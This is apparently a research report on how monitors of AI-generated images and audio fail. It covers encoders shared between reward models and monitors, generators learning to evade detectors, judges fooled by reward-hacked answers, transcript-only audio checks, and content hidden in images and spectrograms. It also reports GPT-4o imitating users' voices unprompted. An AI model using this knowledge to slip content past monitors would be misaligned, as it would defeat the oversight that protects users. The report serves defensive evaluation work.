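A bias that no rater would notice could therefore have a noticeable effect on a generator, but this is only a calculation. Participants chose the more cat-like image, not the better one, and nobody has shown that these changes affect what people like. A reward model would also need a lot of data to learn the preference. Even estimating one preference rate with a margin of error of 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 choices.

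Earlier studies of more obvious fooling images disagree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict how a machine will label such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. The later experiments have better controls, but their effect is still small. People and networks share some sensitivities, but a reviewer can't rely on their own impression of an image to predict how a monitor will respond.

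### Invisible watermarks

Invisible watermarks are a common example of content that software can detect but people cannot. Google's SynthID marks generated images and audio so that a detector can identify them later.

A simple textbook watermark shows how this is possible. The software follows a secret random pattern and makes each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker. To check an image, the detector multiplies each pixel by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and averages the results. The average should be about 1 for a marked image and 0 for an unmarked one. If the picture's brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the random error over a million pixels is

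50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05

so the mark is 20 times as large as the typical error. Nobody looking at the picture can add up a million changes of one level each. Commercial watermarks are more elaborate, partly because they have to survive cropping and compression.

However, a general vision-language model without the watermark's pattern would probably miss the watermark, just as a person would. But models can respond to other inputs that people do not perceive.

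### When the reward model and the monitor share an encoder

Developers may hope that a monitor will catch whatever a reward model gets wrong. Suppose each misses a hidden symbol in 30% of the images that contain it. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 9% of those images. If they always make the same errors, the figure is 30%. In general, with a miss rate of p and a correlation of φ between their errors, the share that both miss is

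p² + φ · p(1 − p)

which is 19.5% when φ is 0.5.

Sharing an encoder could raise φ. Many image reward models, including HPS and Aesthetic Score, are built on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. So are two of the classifiers in Qu and colleagues' study, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The system in *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a single encoder for both a score and a written critique, so the critique isn't an independent check on the score.

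Whether training exploits an error shared by the reward model and the monitor depends on the kind of error. If their encoder produces identical tokens for a picture with a hidden word and one without, the reward model must score them equally, so training does not favour the word. The risk is greater if the encoder responds to the word but represents it as something else, such as attractive contrast. The contrast then raises the reward, so training produces more of these pictures, while the monitor receives nothing that resembles text. If the reward includes a detector, as in *RealGen* (2025), the generator learns to evade the detector, which is then no longer an independent check.

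No published study, including any from 2025 or 2026, appears to have trained an image or audio generator against a reward model and then compared a monitor that shares the reward model's encoder with one that doesn't. Feather and colleagues provide an indirect clue. They found that other networks recognised metamers from a standard sound network more easily than those from a comparable vision network, and suggest this might be because all the sound networks began with the same simulated inner ear.

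Using different encoders doesn't guarantee different errors, though. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the rewards that led to distorted objects included an object detector and a vision-language model as well as HPS. On 202 pairs of clean and faulty images, the detector scored both images equally in 143 pairs, and the vision-language model did so in 149. A check that the researchers tuned on about 200 examples to look for these faults scored the clean image higher in 161 pairs. Ban and colleagues added a similar check after finding that some reward models encouraged visible, garbled text that nobody had requested.

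*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 questions on which three separately trained models with different encoders gave the same confident wrong answer. The researchers selected these questions because the models agreed, so the questions don't show how common such agreement is. Errors can also coincide by chance when they are frequent. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models that judged other models' outputs sometimes missed more than half of the planted errors. Two judges that each miss half of the errors independently would both miss about a quarter of them.

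The most detailed experiments on whether errors carry over from one judge to another involve text. Zhou (*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, 2026) trained a Qwen model on school mathematics, using its own judgments as the reward. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were correct throughout. Llama and Gemma judges, from two other model families, also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

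Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that all the judges share. But the judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so all three would have accepted a wrong answer about 47% of the time even if their errors were independent. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from the judges' high individual acceptance rates, and the remaining 8 percentage points came from errors that coincided more often than chance would predict.

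*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found less carry-over between judges. Wang trained small models against Qwen judges, then showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled them. On the scale used, 0 means the judge was fooled no more often than before training, and 1 means it accepted every wrong answer. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 with Llama, and those that had fooled two larger ones scored 0.07 to 0.36. Using a judge from a different model family therefore gave substantial protection in some cases and much less in others.

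*VLTest* (2026), a study of errors in vision-language models, took the precaution of using a judge from a different model family with a different vision encoder. To find out how much a separate encoder helps with generated images, a team could train a generator against one reward model and run two monitors on its outputs before and after training. Both monitors would start with the same miss rate, but only one would share the reward model's encoder. People would need to check the images in several views to find what was hidden in them. If sharing an encoder matters, the monitor that shares it should miss more after training than the other.

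## Tests of monitors for generated audio

In many audio monitors, the component that makes the decision receives only a transcript of the sound, so these monitors can fail in a way that has no close parallel in image monitors.

Suppose a speech generator produces a clip in which a well-known politician's voice whispers "Don't worry, nobody will hurt you" while somebody screams in the background. The words are harmless, but the whisper, the voice and the scream might break a rule, so a monitor can block the clip only if at least one of those three affects its decision.

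### Three designs

A *transcript check* uses speech-recognition software to turn the audio into text. A text classifier then scores the text for categories such as threats or fraud, and the operator blocks anything above a set score. This costs little for a company that already moderates text. The classifier passes the politician's clip because the transcript contains only six reassuring words.

A *sound detector* works on the recording itself. An encoder converts the waveform into a list of numbers that summarises how it sounds, and a small classifier uses those numbers to score each category the developers chose, such as gunfire or a child's voice. The detector might pick up the scream and the politician, but it doesn't score anything outside its categories or identify the words spoken.

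An *audio-language model* can also act as a judge. Its encoder turns the sound into tokens, a layer called a projector converts them into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes a verdict. The encoder receives the words, whisper, voice and scream, but some of them may not affect the verdict.

| Design | Words | Tone | Speaker's identity | Background sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
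| Transcript check | Yes, if transcribed correctly | No | Only if the words reveal it | Rarely |
| Sound detector | No | Only if trained to score it | Only in relation to voices it has been given | Only the types it was trained on |
| Audio-language judge | Yes | Received, but may go unused | Received, but the model may decline to name anyone | Received, but may go unused |

### How OpenAI checked GPT-4o

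OpenAI used the first two designs together for GPT-4o, a model that accepts and produces speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company converted its existing text tests into speech, played them to the model, and scored only the text of the replies unless a test was about the voice. On one set of safety tests, the model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. Refusals therefore carried over into speech, but these scores don't measure how the replies sounded. OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript leaves out background noises, sound effects and a change of voice.

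In the live product, OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it can be more evocative than the same words in text, but enforced the restriction by checking a transcript of the user's request. A separate filter blocked music.

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. In response, OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice as the model speaks and stops the output if the two don't match. This task is easier than recognising a speaker because the classifier needs information only about the approved voices, so it can reject an imitation of a user whose voice is new to it.

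The classifier's *precision* is the share of flagged clips that had the wrong voice, and its *recall* is the share of wrong-voice clips that it flagged.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI reports perfect recall but doesn't give the number of clips. If the test had 300 wrong-voice clips and the classifier caught them all, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

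Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common the problem is:

precision = r · R / (r · R + (1 − r) · F)

Here r is the share of clips with the wrong voice, R is the recall and F is the share of normal clips that the classifier flags by mistake. If half of OpenAI's English test clips had the wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 implies that F was about 4%. If the wrong voice then turned up in only 1 in 1,000 real conversations, precision would drop to about 2%, and nearly all the interruptions would be mistakes. OpenAI doesn't report the mix of its test clips, so the real precision could be much higher. It does say the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

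### When the transcript leaves out speech

A transcript check also depends on where the transcript comes from. Some voice services supply a transcript with the audio, and a developer may treat it as a record of what the user heard.

In *Bug Report*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a shopping assistant built on the voice model gpt-realtime-2. The assistant listed six protection plans for a customer in Germany, then offered to cancel a subscription and gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The logged transcript stopped after the word "I", just before the irrelevant part, but the audio continued for several more seconds. The user noticed the fault two or three times in about two weeks and found no error message.

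This is one customer's account, so it can't show how common the fault is. But even a perfect text classifier would have found nothing wrong in the log. Running separate speech-recognition software on the finished audio would probably have caught the extra sentence, and any other words the model spoke but didn't log, though it would have added some delay.

### What developers report about current voice models

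OpenAI's newer voice models can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), automated checks run on both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. The checks can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the call.

OpenAI also built new tests around the way people use voice. For one set, it transcribed recordings from users who had agreed to share them, generated replies and judged whether the replies were safe. For another, it wrote difficult prompts and converted them into speech. On the second set, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour and 0.84 for mental health, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 for the older voice model. On the real recordings, it scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the older model, though OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. The comparison on real recordings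 favours the newer models because OpenAI chose cases that the older models had handled badly.

All the scored categories, which also include hate, gore and self-harm, are about what the model says. The card doesn't state whether the graders judged the sound of the replies or only the text. Testers tried child-like voices, impersonation and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the models followed its policy on voice cloning by default, but gives no scores for any of these tests. The card also doesn't repeat the 2024 precision and recall figures, so outsiders can't tell whether detection of the wrong voice has improved.

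That detection may have become harder. GPT-4o could use only a few preset voices, but developers can now use custom ones, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026). A classifier that compares output with approved voices therefore needs a different reference for each customer. The July scores also don't apply to GPT-Live-1.1, which has a separate card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. Paying ChatGPT users have had that version since 15 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

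Google publishes less about sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives benchmark scores for reasoning about speech and carrying out spoken requests. It lists six kinds of forbidden content, from hate speech to bad medical advice, but gives no safety scores for the audio.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) says that the voices in its live translator can be inconsistent and may shift after long pauses. An earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, said that they may "change gender". Google lists this as a limitation of the product and doesn't say how often it happens. OpenAI had treated a similar fault in GPT-4o, imitating the user's voice, as a safety risk, perhaps because that is more alarming than a change in an interpreter's voice. A transcript would not reveal either fault.

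### AudioGuard

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) compares the three designs most directly. Its monitor runs a sound detector and a transcript check side by side, then combines the results.

The sound detector, SoundGuard, gives scores for more than 6,000 public figures, for a child's voice, and for sounds such as gunfire and screams. The other half uses Whisper to transcribe the speech and a small language model, TextGuard, to score the transcript for 15 kinds of risk. The operator then writes rules that combine the two. A rule is triggered when

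s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound k in the rule, and c_j ≥ τ_j for every content risk j in the rule

where s and c are the scores and τ is the threshold, 0.5 in the main tests. Under a rule against public figures spreading misinformation, a clip that scores 0.8 for a politician's voice and 0.7 for misinformation triggers the rule, but a clip that scores 0.8 and 0.4 doesn't. Splitting the work this way lets an operator change a rule without retraining anything, and see which score caused a block.

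SoundGuard's list lets it recognise a politician's cloned voice but not a neighbour's. OpenAI's classifier would reject both because neither is an approved voice. But OpenAI's approach doesn't work for screening files that users upload, since those can contain any voice.

To test the system, Kang and colleagues built a benchmark with 13,535 English clips and translated some of the spoken ones into 16 other languages. The benchmark includes cloned celebrities, children's voices and harmful sounds without speech, along with harmless clips that resemble violations, such as sirens in a film. The table shows the results for the spoken clips, where "Sound" mostly means identifying the speaker as a particular celebrity, a child or neither.

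| System | Content correct | Sound correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 82.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 3n | 80.1% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.3% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Gemini 3 judged the words about as well as AudioGuard, so nearly all of AudioGuard's lead came from judging the voice. The gap was much smaller on clips without speech, where AudioGuard scored 87.6% and Gemini 3 scored 74.9%.

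Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The last two columns are identical for all six systems, which would mean that no system ever got the sound right and the content wrong. On a separate set of clips made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, AudioGuard reportedly got both parts right 89.0% of the time but the sound alone right only 79.0%, which is impossible. AudioGuard probably still leads on spoken clips, because if the separate scores are correct, it got both parts right at least 76.8% of the time (83.2 + 93.6 − 100), and Gemini 3 did so at most 35.7% of the time.

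That lead is harder to interpret because of the question the judges had to answer. Kang and colleagues asked each audio-language model to name the celebrity, or to write "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", in a fixed format. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and reported that it correctly refused 98% of the time. If GPT-Audio had similar training, part of its low score reflects a privacy rule. The prompt also didn't mention gunfire, screams or any other background sound, which may have lowered the judges' scores on those sounds. A fairer test would ask whether two clips have the same speaker, or whether the speaker sounds like a child.

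### What the benchmark left out

Kang and colleagues filtered the unsafe clips for difficulty. They kept a clip only if it sounded natural, an off-the-shelf transcript check failed to flag it, and human reviewers agreed that it clearly broke a rule.

The second condition means that the benchmark can't show how often ordinary transcript checks fail. If such a check catches 900 of 1,000 unsafe clips, it will score zero on a benchmark made from the other 100. Violations that pass the filter may still be detectable in text. TextGuard judged the content of 93.6% of the spoken clips correctly from transcripts alone, so many of them had evidently got past a weak classifier. Training on imperfect transcripts also helped, since TextGuard's accuracy fell to 90.2% when Kang and colleagues trained it without text that had been turned into speech and transcribed again.

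The human check creates a different bias, which matters more for view-dependent content. Three annotators reviewed the clips, and Kang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. Like the agreement filter on Ma and colleagues' image pairs, this rule can discard content that depends on the equipment, such as a low rumble that two annotators hear on headphones and the third misses on laptop speakers. Kang and colleagues report 100% agreement on the remaining clips, but this follows from the rule. They don't describe the annotators' equipment.

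AudioGuard would have missed any removed sounds above 8,000 Hz too, since SoundGuard's encoder has the same upper limit as Whisper.

### Judging tone from the words

The whisper in the politician's clip is a harder case, because AudioGuard has no score for tone. An audio-language judge ought to do better. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the tone they receive.

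The researchers used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispering. Since the words stay the same, a model can tell the styles apart only by the sound. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to identify the style, always testing on a speaker who was not in the training data. They then asked each model to describe the tone and sorted the answers by keyword.

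To measure what drove the answers, they calculated

leakage = I(answer, words) / (I(answer, words) + I(answer, style))

where I measures how much two things reveal about each other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. A leakage near 1 means that the model's description of the tone depends on the words, and a leakage near 0 means that it depends on the delivery.

| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
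|---|---|---|---|
| Style identified by the best encoder probe | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Style identified in the model's answer | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |
| Whispering identified in the answer | 1.2% | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| Sadness identified in the answer | 3.8% | 30.4% | 1.7% |
| Sentences given the same tone in all seven styles | 30.5% | 0.6% | 19.9% |
| Leakage | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Leakage with sentences sorted into seven groups | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

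Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. All three models therefore encoded the style well, but two of them hardly used it. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry and a weather forecast as neutral in every style, including laughing and whispering. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the style, even for the forecast. The other two models lost the information after the encoder, as did the vision models that encoded visual evidence without using it.

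Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training, because Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which would encourage it to retain information about delivery. That is plausible, since Qwen2-Audio has a nearly identical encoder, but the two models also differ in their projectors and language models. Retraining only Qwen2-Audio's projector left its leakage unchanged at 0.98.

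The last row of the table calls for some caution because there are far more sentences than styles, which pushes the first leakage measure towards 1. When the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the seven styles, the order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma's score fell from 0.84 to 0.32. By that measure, its answers depend more on delivery than on words. The evidence of leakage is much stronger for Qwen2-Audio.

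The keyword sorting may also have contributed. The prompt called for both what the person was saying and how they said it, so an answer could quote "Happy reading!" and then describe a whisper. If the software searched the whole answer, it would have recorded "happy", because it checked for that word first. The software also counted "sleepy" as wrong for sad speech, although Qwen2.5-Omni's answer fit the slow, quiet delivery.

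These are fairly small open models, so stronger commercial judges may use tone better. An operator could run the same test on its own judge by giving it one sentence spoken in several ways and counting how often the verdict changes.

A transcript check may also be able to cover tone with little extra computation. Koduru and colleagues found that a probe could identify the style with about 83% accuracy from the encoder of Whisper, which was trained only to transcribe. Because the encoder's output still contains information about tone, a small detector could use it to flag a menacing whisper without a second encoder. The data included only four speakers, so accuracy on other voices is uncertain.

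### Comparing monitors with listeners

None of these evaluations, including those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cards, reports comparing a monitor with people who heard the same clips on different equipment. Koduru and colleagues didn't ask listeners to name the styles, so it isn't known whether people would recognise "confused", which no model identified more than 6% of the time. Kang and colleagues came closest to varying the playback when they mixed background noise into the spoken clips, but they didn't test listeners. With the noise, AudioGuard's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.3% and Gemini 3's barely changed.

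A monitor and a human reviewer can disagree about a clip because the monitor analyzes the file, while the reviewer hears it through particular equipment. For example, a sound detector might correctly flag a faint voice under music. If the reviewer plays the clip on a laptop, hears only music and dismisses the warning, the operator will record a false alarm. After enough of these, the operator may raise the detection threshold and lose correct detections.

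A useful study would use clips whose content is known from how they were made, so the correct answers don't depend on what listeners notice. It could play 200 clips, half with something hard to hear and half without, over headphones, a laptop, a phone's speaker and an ordinary phone call. Phone calls belong in the test because OpenAI now offers GPT-Live-1 for telephony, and traditional lines carry little above 3,400 Hz. With five listeners for each clip in each setting, the study would need 4,000 judgments. Eighty people could each judge 50 different clips. At 20 seconds per judgment, this would take about 22 hours in total.

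The researchers would have to measure the volume and test the listeners' hearing, and the listeners should range widely in age. After a listener's first answer, the researchers could replay the clip on the same equipment with a hint, to separate sounds the listener couldn't hear from sounds the listener didn't notice. The monitors would receive the original files and recordings made at the listener's position in each setting. For every setting, the researchers could count the clips that only people caught, that only the monitor caught, and that both missed, along with how often people and the monitor raised false alarms on clips with nothing hidden in them.

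## Trials of review with altered views and measuring instruments

Reviewers who check a monitor's warnings could use better tools than an ordinary screen or laptop speaker. The best-tested tools come from research on image compression, where people have to spot damage that is normally too slight to notice.

### Making small differences visible

Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, tested three aids, alone and together. Zooming cropped a picture to half its width and height and enlarged the crop to the original size. Amplification doubled the difference between the damaged picture and the original at each pixel:

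new value = original + 2 × (damaged − original)

Flicker alternated the damaged picture with the original eight times a second, so any difference between them flashed. Online participants judged which of two versions differed more from the original. The table shows their accuracy across seven kinds of damage, with "not sure" counted as half a correct answer.

| Aid | Correct answers | Average time |
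|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 2.3 seconds |
| Amplification | 80.0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Zooming | 80.0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Flicker | 84.7% | 2.2 seconds |
| Zooming and flicker | 88.0% | 2.0 seconds |
| All three | 86.3% | 2.0 seconds |

The aids helped most when the damage was slight. When people compared the least damaged version with the original, they were right 52% of the time without the aids, which is close to guessing, and 88% of the time with all three.

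Men and colleagues note that participants in quality tests may be tempted to zoom in or move closer, but researchers ask them not to so that everyone works under the same conditions. This rule, like the ITU's fixed viewing distances, can keep participants from seeing content that appears only in another view.

The JPEG committee, which maintains the JPEG image formats, developed a standard test that uses these aids. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the test on five pictures, each compressed by five methods, with about 440,000 answers collected. The aids roughly doubled the measured differences between versions, which made the results about twice as precise. The researchers then scaled the differences back down, because users see the pictures without aids. The method is now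 an international standard, ISO/IEC 29170-3.

Careless work was a bigger problem than poor eyesight. Testolina and colleagues discarded 47% of the batches of answers because workers got more than 30% of the easiest questions wrong. Those questions paired the original picture with one that had the heaviest damage. A review team that buys aided judgments online would need similar test questions.

Amplification and flicker also require an undamaged original, which a newly generated picture doesn't have. Zooming can work without an original, but on its own it raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and it would make the word BREAD harder to see.

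When a model edits a photograph that a user uploaded, there is an original to compare with the result. Switching rapidly between the two images would show a reviewer what the model changed, including faint texture. For audio, subtracting the original recording from the edited one leaves what the edit added, provided the two are exactly aligned.

### Blur that protects reviewers

Some review tools make images less clear to spare reviewers the full effect of violent or sexual pictures. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared six designs, using about 100 online workers for each. Every worker sorted nine images into categories such as "sex and nudity", "graphic content" and "safe". Three designs began with a strong blur that workers could reduce with a slider, or remove from a small area by clicking or hovering with the mouse.

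| Design | Change in accuracy | Would feel emotionally drained by the work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points | 18% |

The losses with fixed blur were statistically significant, and the changes with the other three designs were not. Hovering significantly reduced exhaustion overall, and the slider improved positive mood. Comfort and the balance of good and bad feelings did not change significantly. Das and colleagues recommend hovering, which seems reasonable, but each worker spent only about 15 minutes on the task, while professional reviewers see such images all day.

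The effects on mood varied between trials. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact in Content Moderation Workers*, Ramakrishnan (2019) tested greyscale and blur in a live review operation. According to Das and colleagues, greyscale improved the reviewers' mood, while blur irritated them. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed videos of car crashes to 280 online workers. Negative emotions rose significantly with either blur or greyscale, but not when software made the videos look like cartoons. Other participants said in interviews that both blur and the cartoon effect made it harder to do the task accurately.

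Making a picture look like a pencil drawing may preserve more of its content than blurring it. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023) asked 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators, to describe filtered pictures. With the drawing filter, 104 could say what the picture showed, compared with 7 for a fully blurred one. Each filter was applied to a different picture in this part of the study, so some of the gap may be due to the pictures. The drawing filter also reduced negative feelings by about 30%.

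All these trials measured accuracy on content that was plain in the original image. For hidden content, blur can have the opposite effect. A standard (Gaussian) blur of strength σ pixels leaves this share of a pattern's contrast:

remaining contrast = e^(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the number of cycles per pixel. Das and colleagues set σ to 7 for the medium blur and 14 for the strong one. Suppose the picture is 800 pixels wide, and use the earlier estimate of three cycles per letter.

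| Content | Cycles per image | Left after medium blur | Left after strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREAD, across the whole picture | 15 | 71% | 26% |
| A line of 30 small letters | 90 | Almost none | Almost none |

Medium blur erases the small print and removes the sharp edges that had masked the word BREAD, but it keeps most of the word's contrast. Blurring helped models find hidden slurs for the same reason. A reviewer who starts with a blurred picture might therefore notice a hidden word that a colleague with the sharp picture would miss. However, a blur filter meant to protect reviewers could also expose them to a hidden Nazi symbol.

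The slider looks like the best of the three adjustable designs for finding hidden content, because it takes the reviewer through many levels of blur. Hovering sharpens only a small patch, so the reviewer may never see the whole picture sharp. A drawing filter might erase soft shadows and the letters they form. Nobody has tested any of these designs on hidden content, and a trial would need both coarse and fine examples.

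### Flash tests and loudness meters

Broadcasters already use instruments to check for flashing that could trigger seizures, a harm most reviewers can't detect from their own reactions. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon in Japan showed red and blue flashing about 12 times a second. More than 600 people, mostly children, went to hospital, many with seizures. Anyone who checked the episode beforehand could see the flashing, but a person without photosensitive epilepsy would not have had a seizure while watching it, and so could have missed the danger.

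More reviewers wouldn't have helped much. *Visually sensitive seizures* (Acharya, Baumer and colleagues, 2022) reports that light flashes, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people. A random panel of 19 would have less than a 0.5% chance of including such a person, and using their seizures as a test would be wrong.

Software measures flashes that could trigger photosensitive seizures. ITU's *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023) defines a potentially harmful flash as a rise and fall in brightness, or the reverse, of at least 20 candelas per square metre when the darker image is below 160 candelas per square metre. For brighter images, the threshold is a contrast of 1/17. A sequence fails if it has more than three flashes in any second and they cover more than a quarter of the screen. Changes to or from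 a saturated red count regardless of brightness.

For example, a sequence fails if a third of the screen flashes between 30 and 60 candelas per square metre five times a second. It passes if the same flashing covers only a fifth of the screen. Two engineers who apply the rule to the same file should get the same result, whether or not either of them finds the flashing unpleasant.

The rule is still based on particular viewing conditions. ITU takes the peak brightness of a standard television picture to be 200 candelas per square metre. A change of 15 passes at that setting but becomes 30 on a screen twice as bright. Stripes can also provoke seizures, and *Visually-provoked seizures*, a consensus statement from the US Epilepsy Foundation, advises designers to avoid those with about 1 to 8 cycles per degree. Forty pairs of stripes across a television 1.2 metres wide have about 1.8 cycles per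 degree from 3 metres away. Shrinking the picture to a 12-centimetre window raises this to about 17, well above that range.

Sources disagree about whether people could do this job. According to the consensus statement, trained inspectors can identify risky patterns. Robin Palmer, in an article for the broadcasting trade site KitPlus, argues that checks must be automatic because nobody can measure so many properties by hand. Both may be right, since an inspector can recognise a suspicious scene without being able to measure its brightness and area.

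A British advertisement for the phone company O2 passed the test, but so many viewers were worried that the Epilepsy Society asked the company to explain its checks. Live programmes are harder to control. *BBC breaches Ofcom's Code about reducing the risk to viewers* (Wilkins, 2015) reports that the BBC broke the British rule during the live final of a singing contest. Palmer adds that only Britain and Japan test strictly, so a good definition doesn't guarantee that broadcasters elsewhere will use it.

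Loudness meters address a less dangerous problem, viewers' complaints that advertisements were louder than programmes. The maximum signal level didn't show this difference, because a heavily processed advertisement can sound louder than a drama with the same peaks. The ITU's meter adjusts the sound for the ear's varying sensitivity to different frequencies, averages its power over time, and leaves out the quietest passages. European broadcasters aim for −23 on this scale, and a US law requires advertisements to match the average loudness of the programmes around them.

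Such a meter measures the whole recording, so it is no use for finding hidden speech. If a voice is 20 decibels quieter than the music around it, it adds 1% to the power and raises the reading by only

10 · log₁₀(1.01) ≈ 0.04 decibels

### Which hidden content an instrument can measure

Flash tests and loudness meters work because the property that causes the trouble has an agreed physical definition. Some view-dependent content has one too.

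| Content | What software could measure | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito tone | Sound level above about 15,000 Hz | Very little |
| Voice with one channel inverted | How much disappears when the channels are added | Whether the words break a rule |
| Texture in CycleGAN's maps | Fine variation in areas that look blank | Whether it carries information |
| BREAD in the market street | Coarse differences between light and dark | Whether they form a word |
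| Hidden Nazi symbol | Coarse differences between light and dark | Whether they form the symbol, and how it is used |

A platform could run the first two checks on every audio file at little cost. The last two measurements are much less useful, because every photograph contains coarse light and dark areas. A slogan differs from ordinary shadows in the arrangement of these areas and what it means, which no threshold for brightness or contrast can detect.

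Compression damage is physical, and researchers have the original for comparison, but they still lack an agreed automatic measure of how visible slight damage is. In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) applied 36 automatic quality measures to 9,618 compressed pictures. Their results conflicted substantially on small differences, especially for damage from AI-based compression.

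The JPEG researchers use a unit called the *just noticeable difference*. Two versions of a picture are one unit apart if people correctly pick the more damaged one 75% of the time. A platform could similarly define hidden content as content that a stated share of people who haven't been told about it can name in a stated view. Testing for this would be slower than a flash test, and the results would depend on who was tested, but different teams could repeat the test and compare their results.

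### Why a list of views stays incomplete

Such a definition still requires somebody to choose the views. A platform might check each image at full size, as a thumbnail, blurred, in greyscale and with its contrast raised. These checks would catch much of the content in the earlier cases, but people can use image generators to hide a second picture in many other ways.

*Visual Anagrams* (2023) presents pictures that show something different when turned upside down, jigsaw puzzles that can be assembled into two different pictures, and images with three or four readings. *Factorized Diffusion* (2024), by Daniel Geng, Inbum Park and Andrew Owens, presents some pictures that change when blurred by motion and others that change when they lose their colour. A greyscale filter meant to protect reviewers could therefore reveal a second picture that the colours had hidden.

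Some sound files also contain a picture, which appears when the sound is displayed as a *spectrogram*, a chart of its frequencies over time. For *Images that Sound* (2024), Ziyang Chen, Daniel Geng and Andrew Owens made spectrograms that look like recognisable pictures and sound natural when played. A reviewer who only listens to such a file will not notice the picture.

These demonstrations use chosen examples and don't show how often people would overlook the second reading. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) notes that conflicts between the readings can make the pictures look rigid and unnatural, particularly with fast generators. This flaw could help raters spot these pictures for now, but removing it is one of the paper's aims.

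Adding views to the list can't cover every possibility. A jigsaw with 16 square pieces has about 21 trillion arrangements, even without rotating any pieces. Software that checked a million arrangements a second would need about eight months for one picture, and a jigsaw cut differently would need its own search.

### Checking only the views that users meet

Users don't cut pictures into 16 pieces and shuffle them, so a platform could check only the thumbnails, crops and full-size images that users see on phones and monitors. This is a good approach for accidental content, because a hidden word does no harm if it appears only in an arrangement that nobody makes.

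Broadcasters already follow a similar principle. The ITU guidance applies to flashes and patterns that are clearly discernible "in normal domestic viewing conditions" and says precautions should be proportionate to the risk. It states that a few very sensitive viewers will remain at risk and suggests filters in their televisions. Protecting them in the broadcast would make the picture worse for everyone else.

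The principle is weaker against people who hide content deliberately, since they can tell their audience how to look. A caption such as "turn your phone upside down" makes an unusual view common. Extremists can share the instruction privately while the image circulates in public, and a platform that checks only normal views will approve the image. But a monitor that also read captions and replies could check the image in any view suggested there.

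If only 1 in 10,000 viewings is upside down, an image viewed 10 million times is still seen that way about 1,000 times. Whether that justifies another check depends on the content, since a call for violence deserves more effort than a rude joke. The usual views also change when a company redesigns its app or sells an image for a billboard, so a list based on users' habits needs regular updates.

It makes sense for most platforms to start by checking the views their own products create, which they know exactly. They could then spend a smaller budget on checking unusual views of a random sample of images and of images that users report. This would leave some views unchecked, but it would show whether those views contain enough harmful content to justify more checks.

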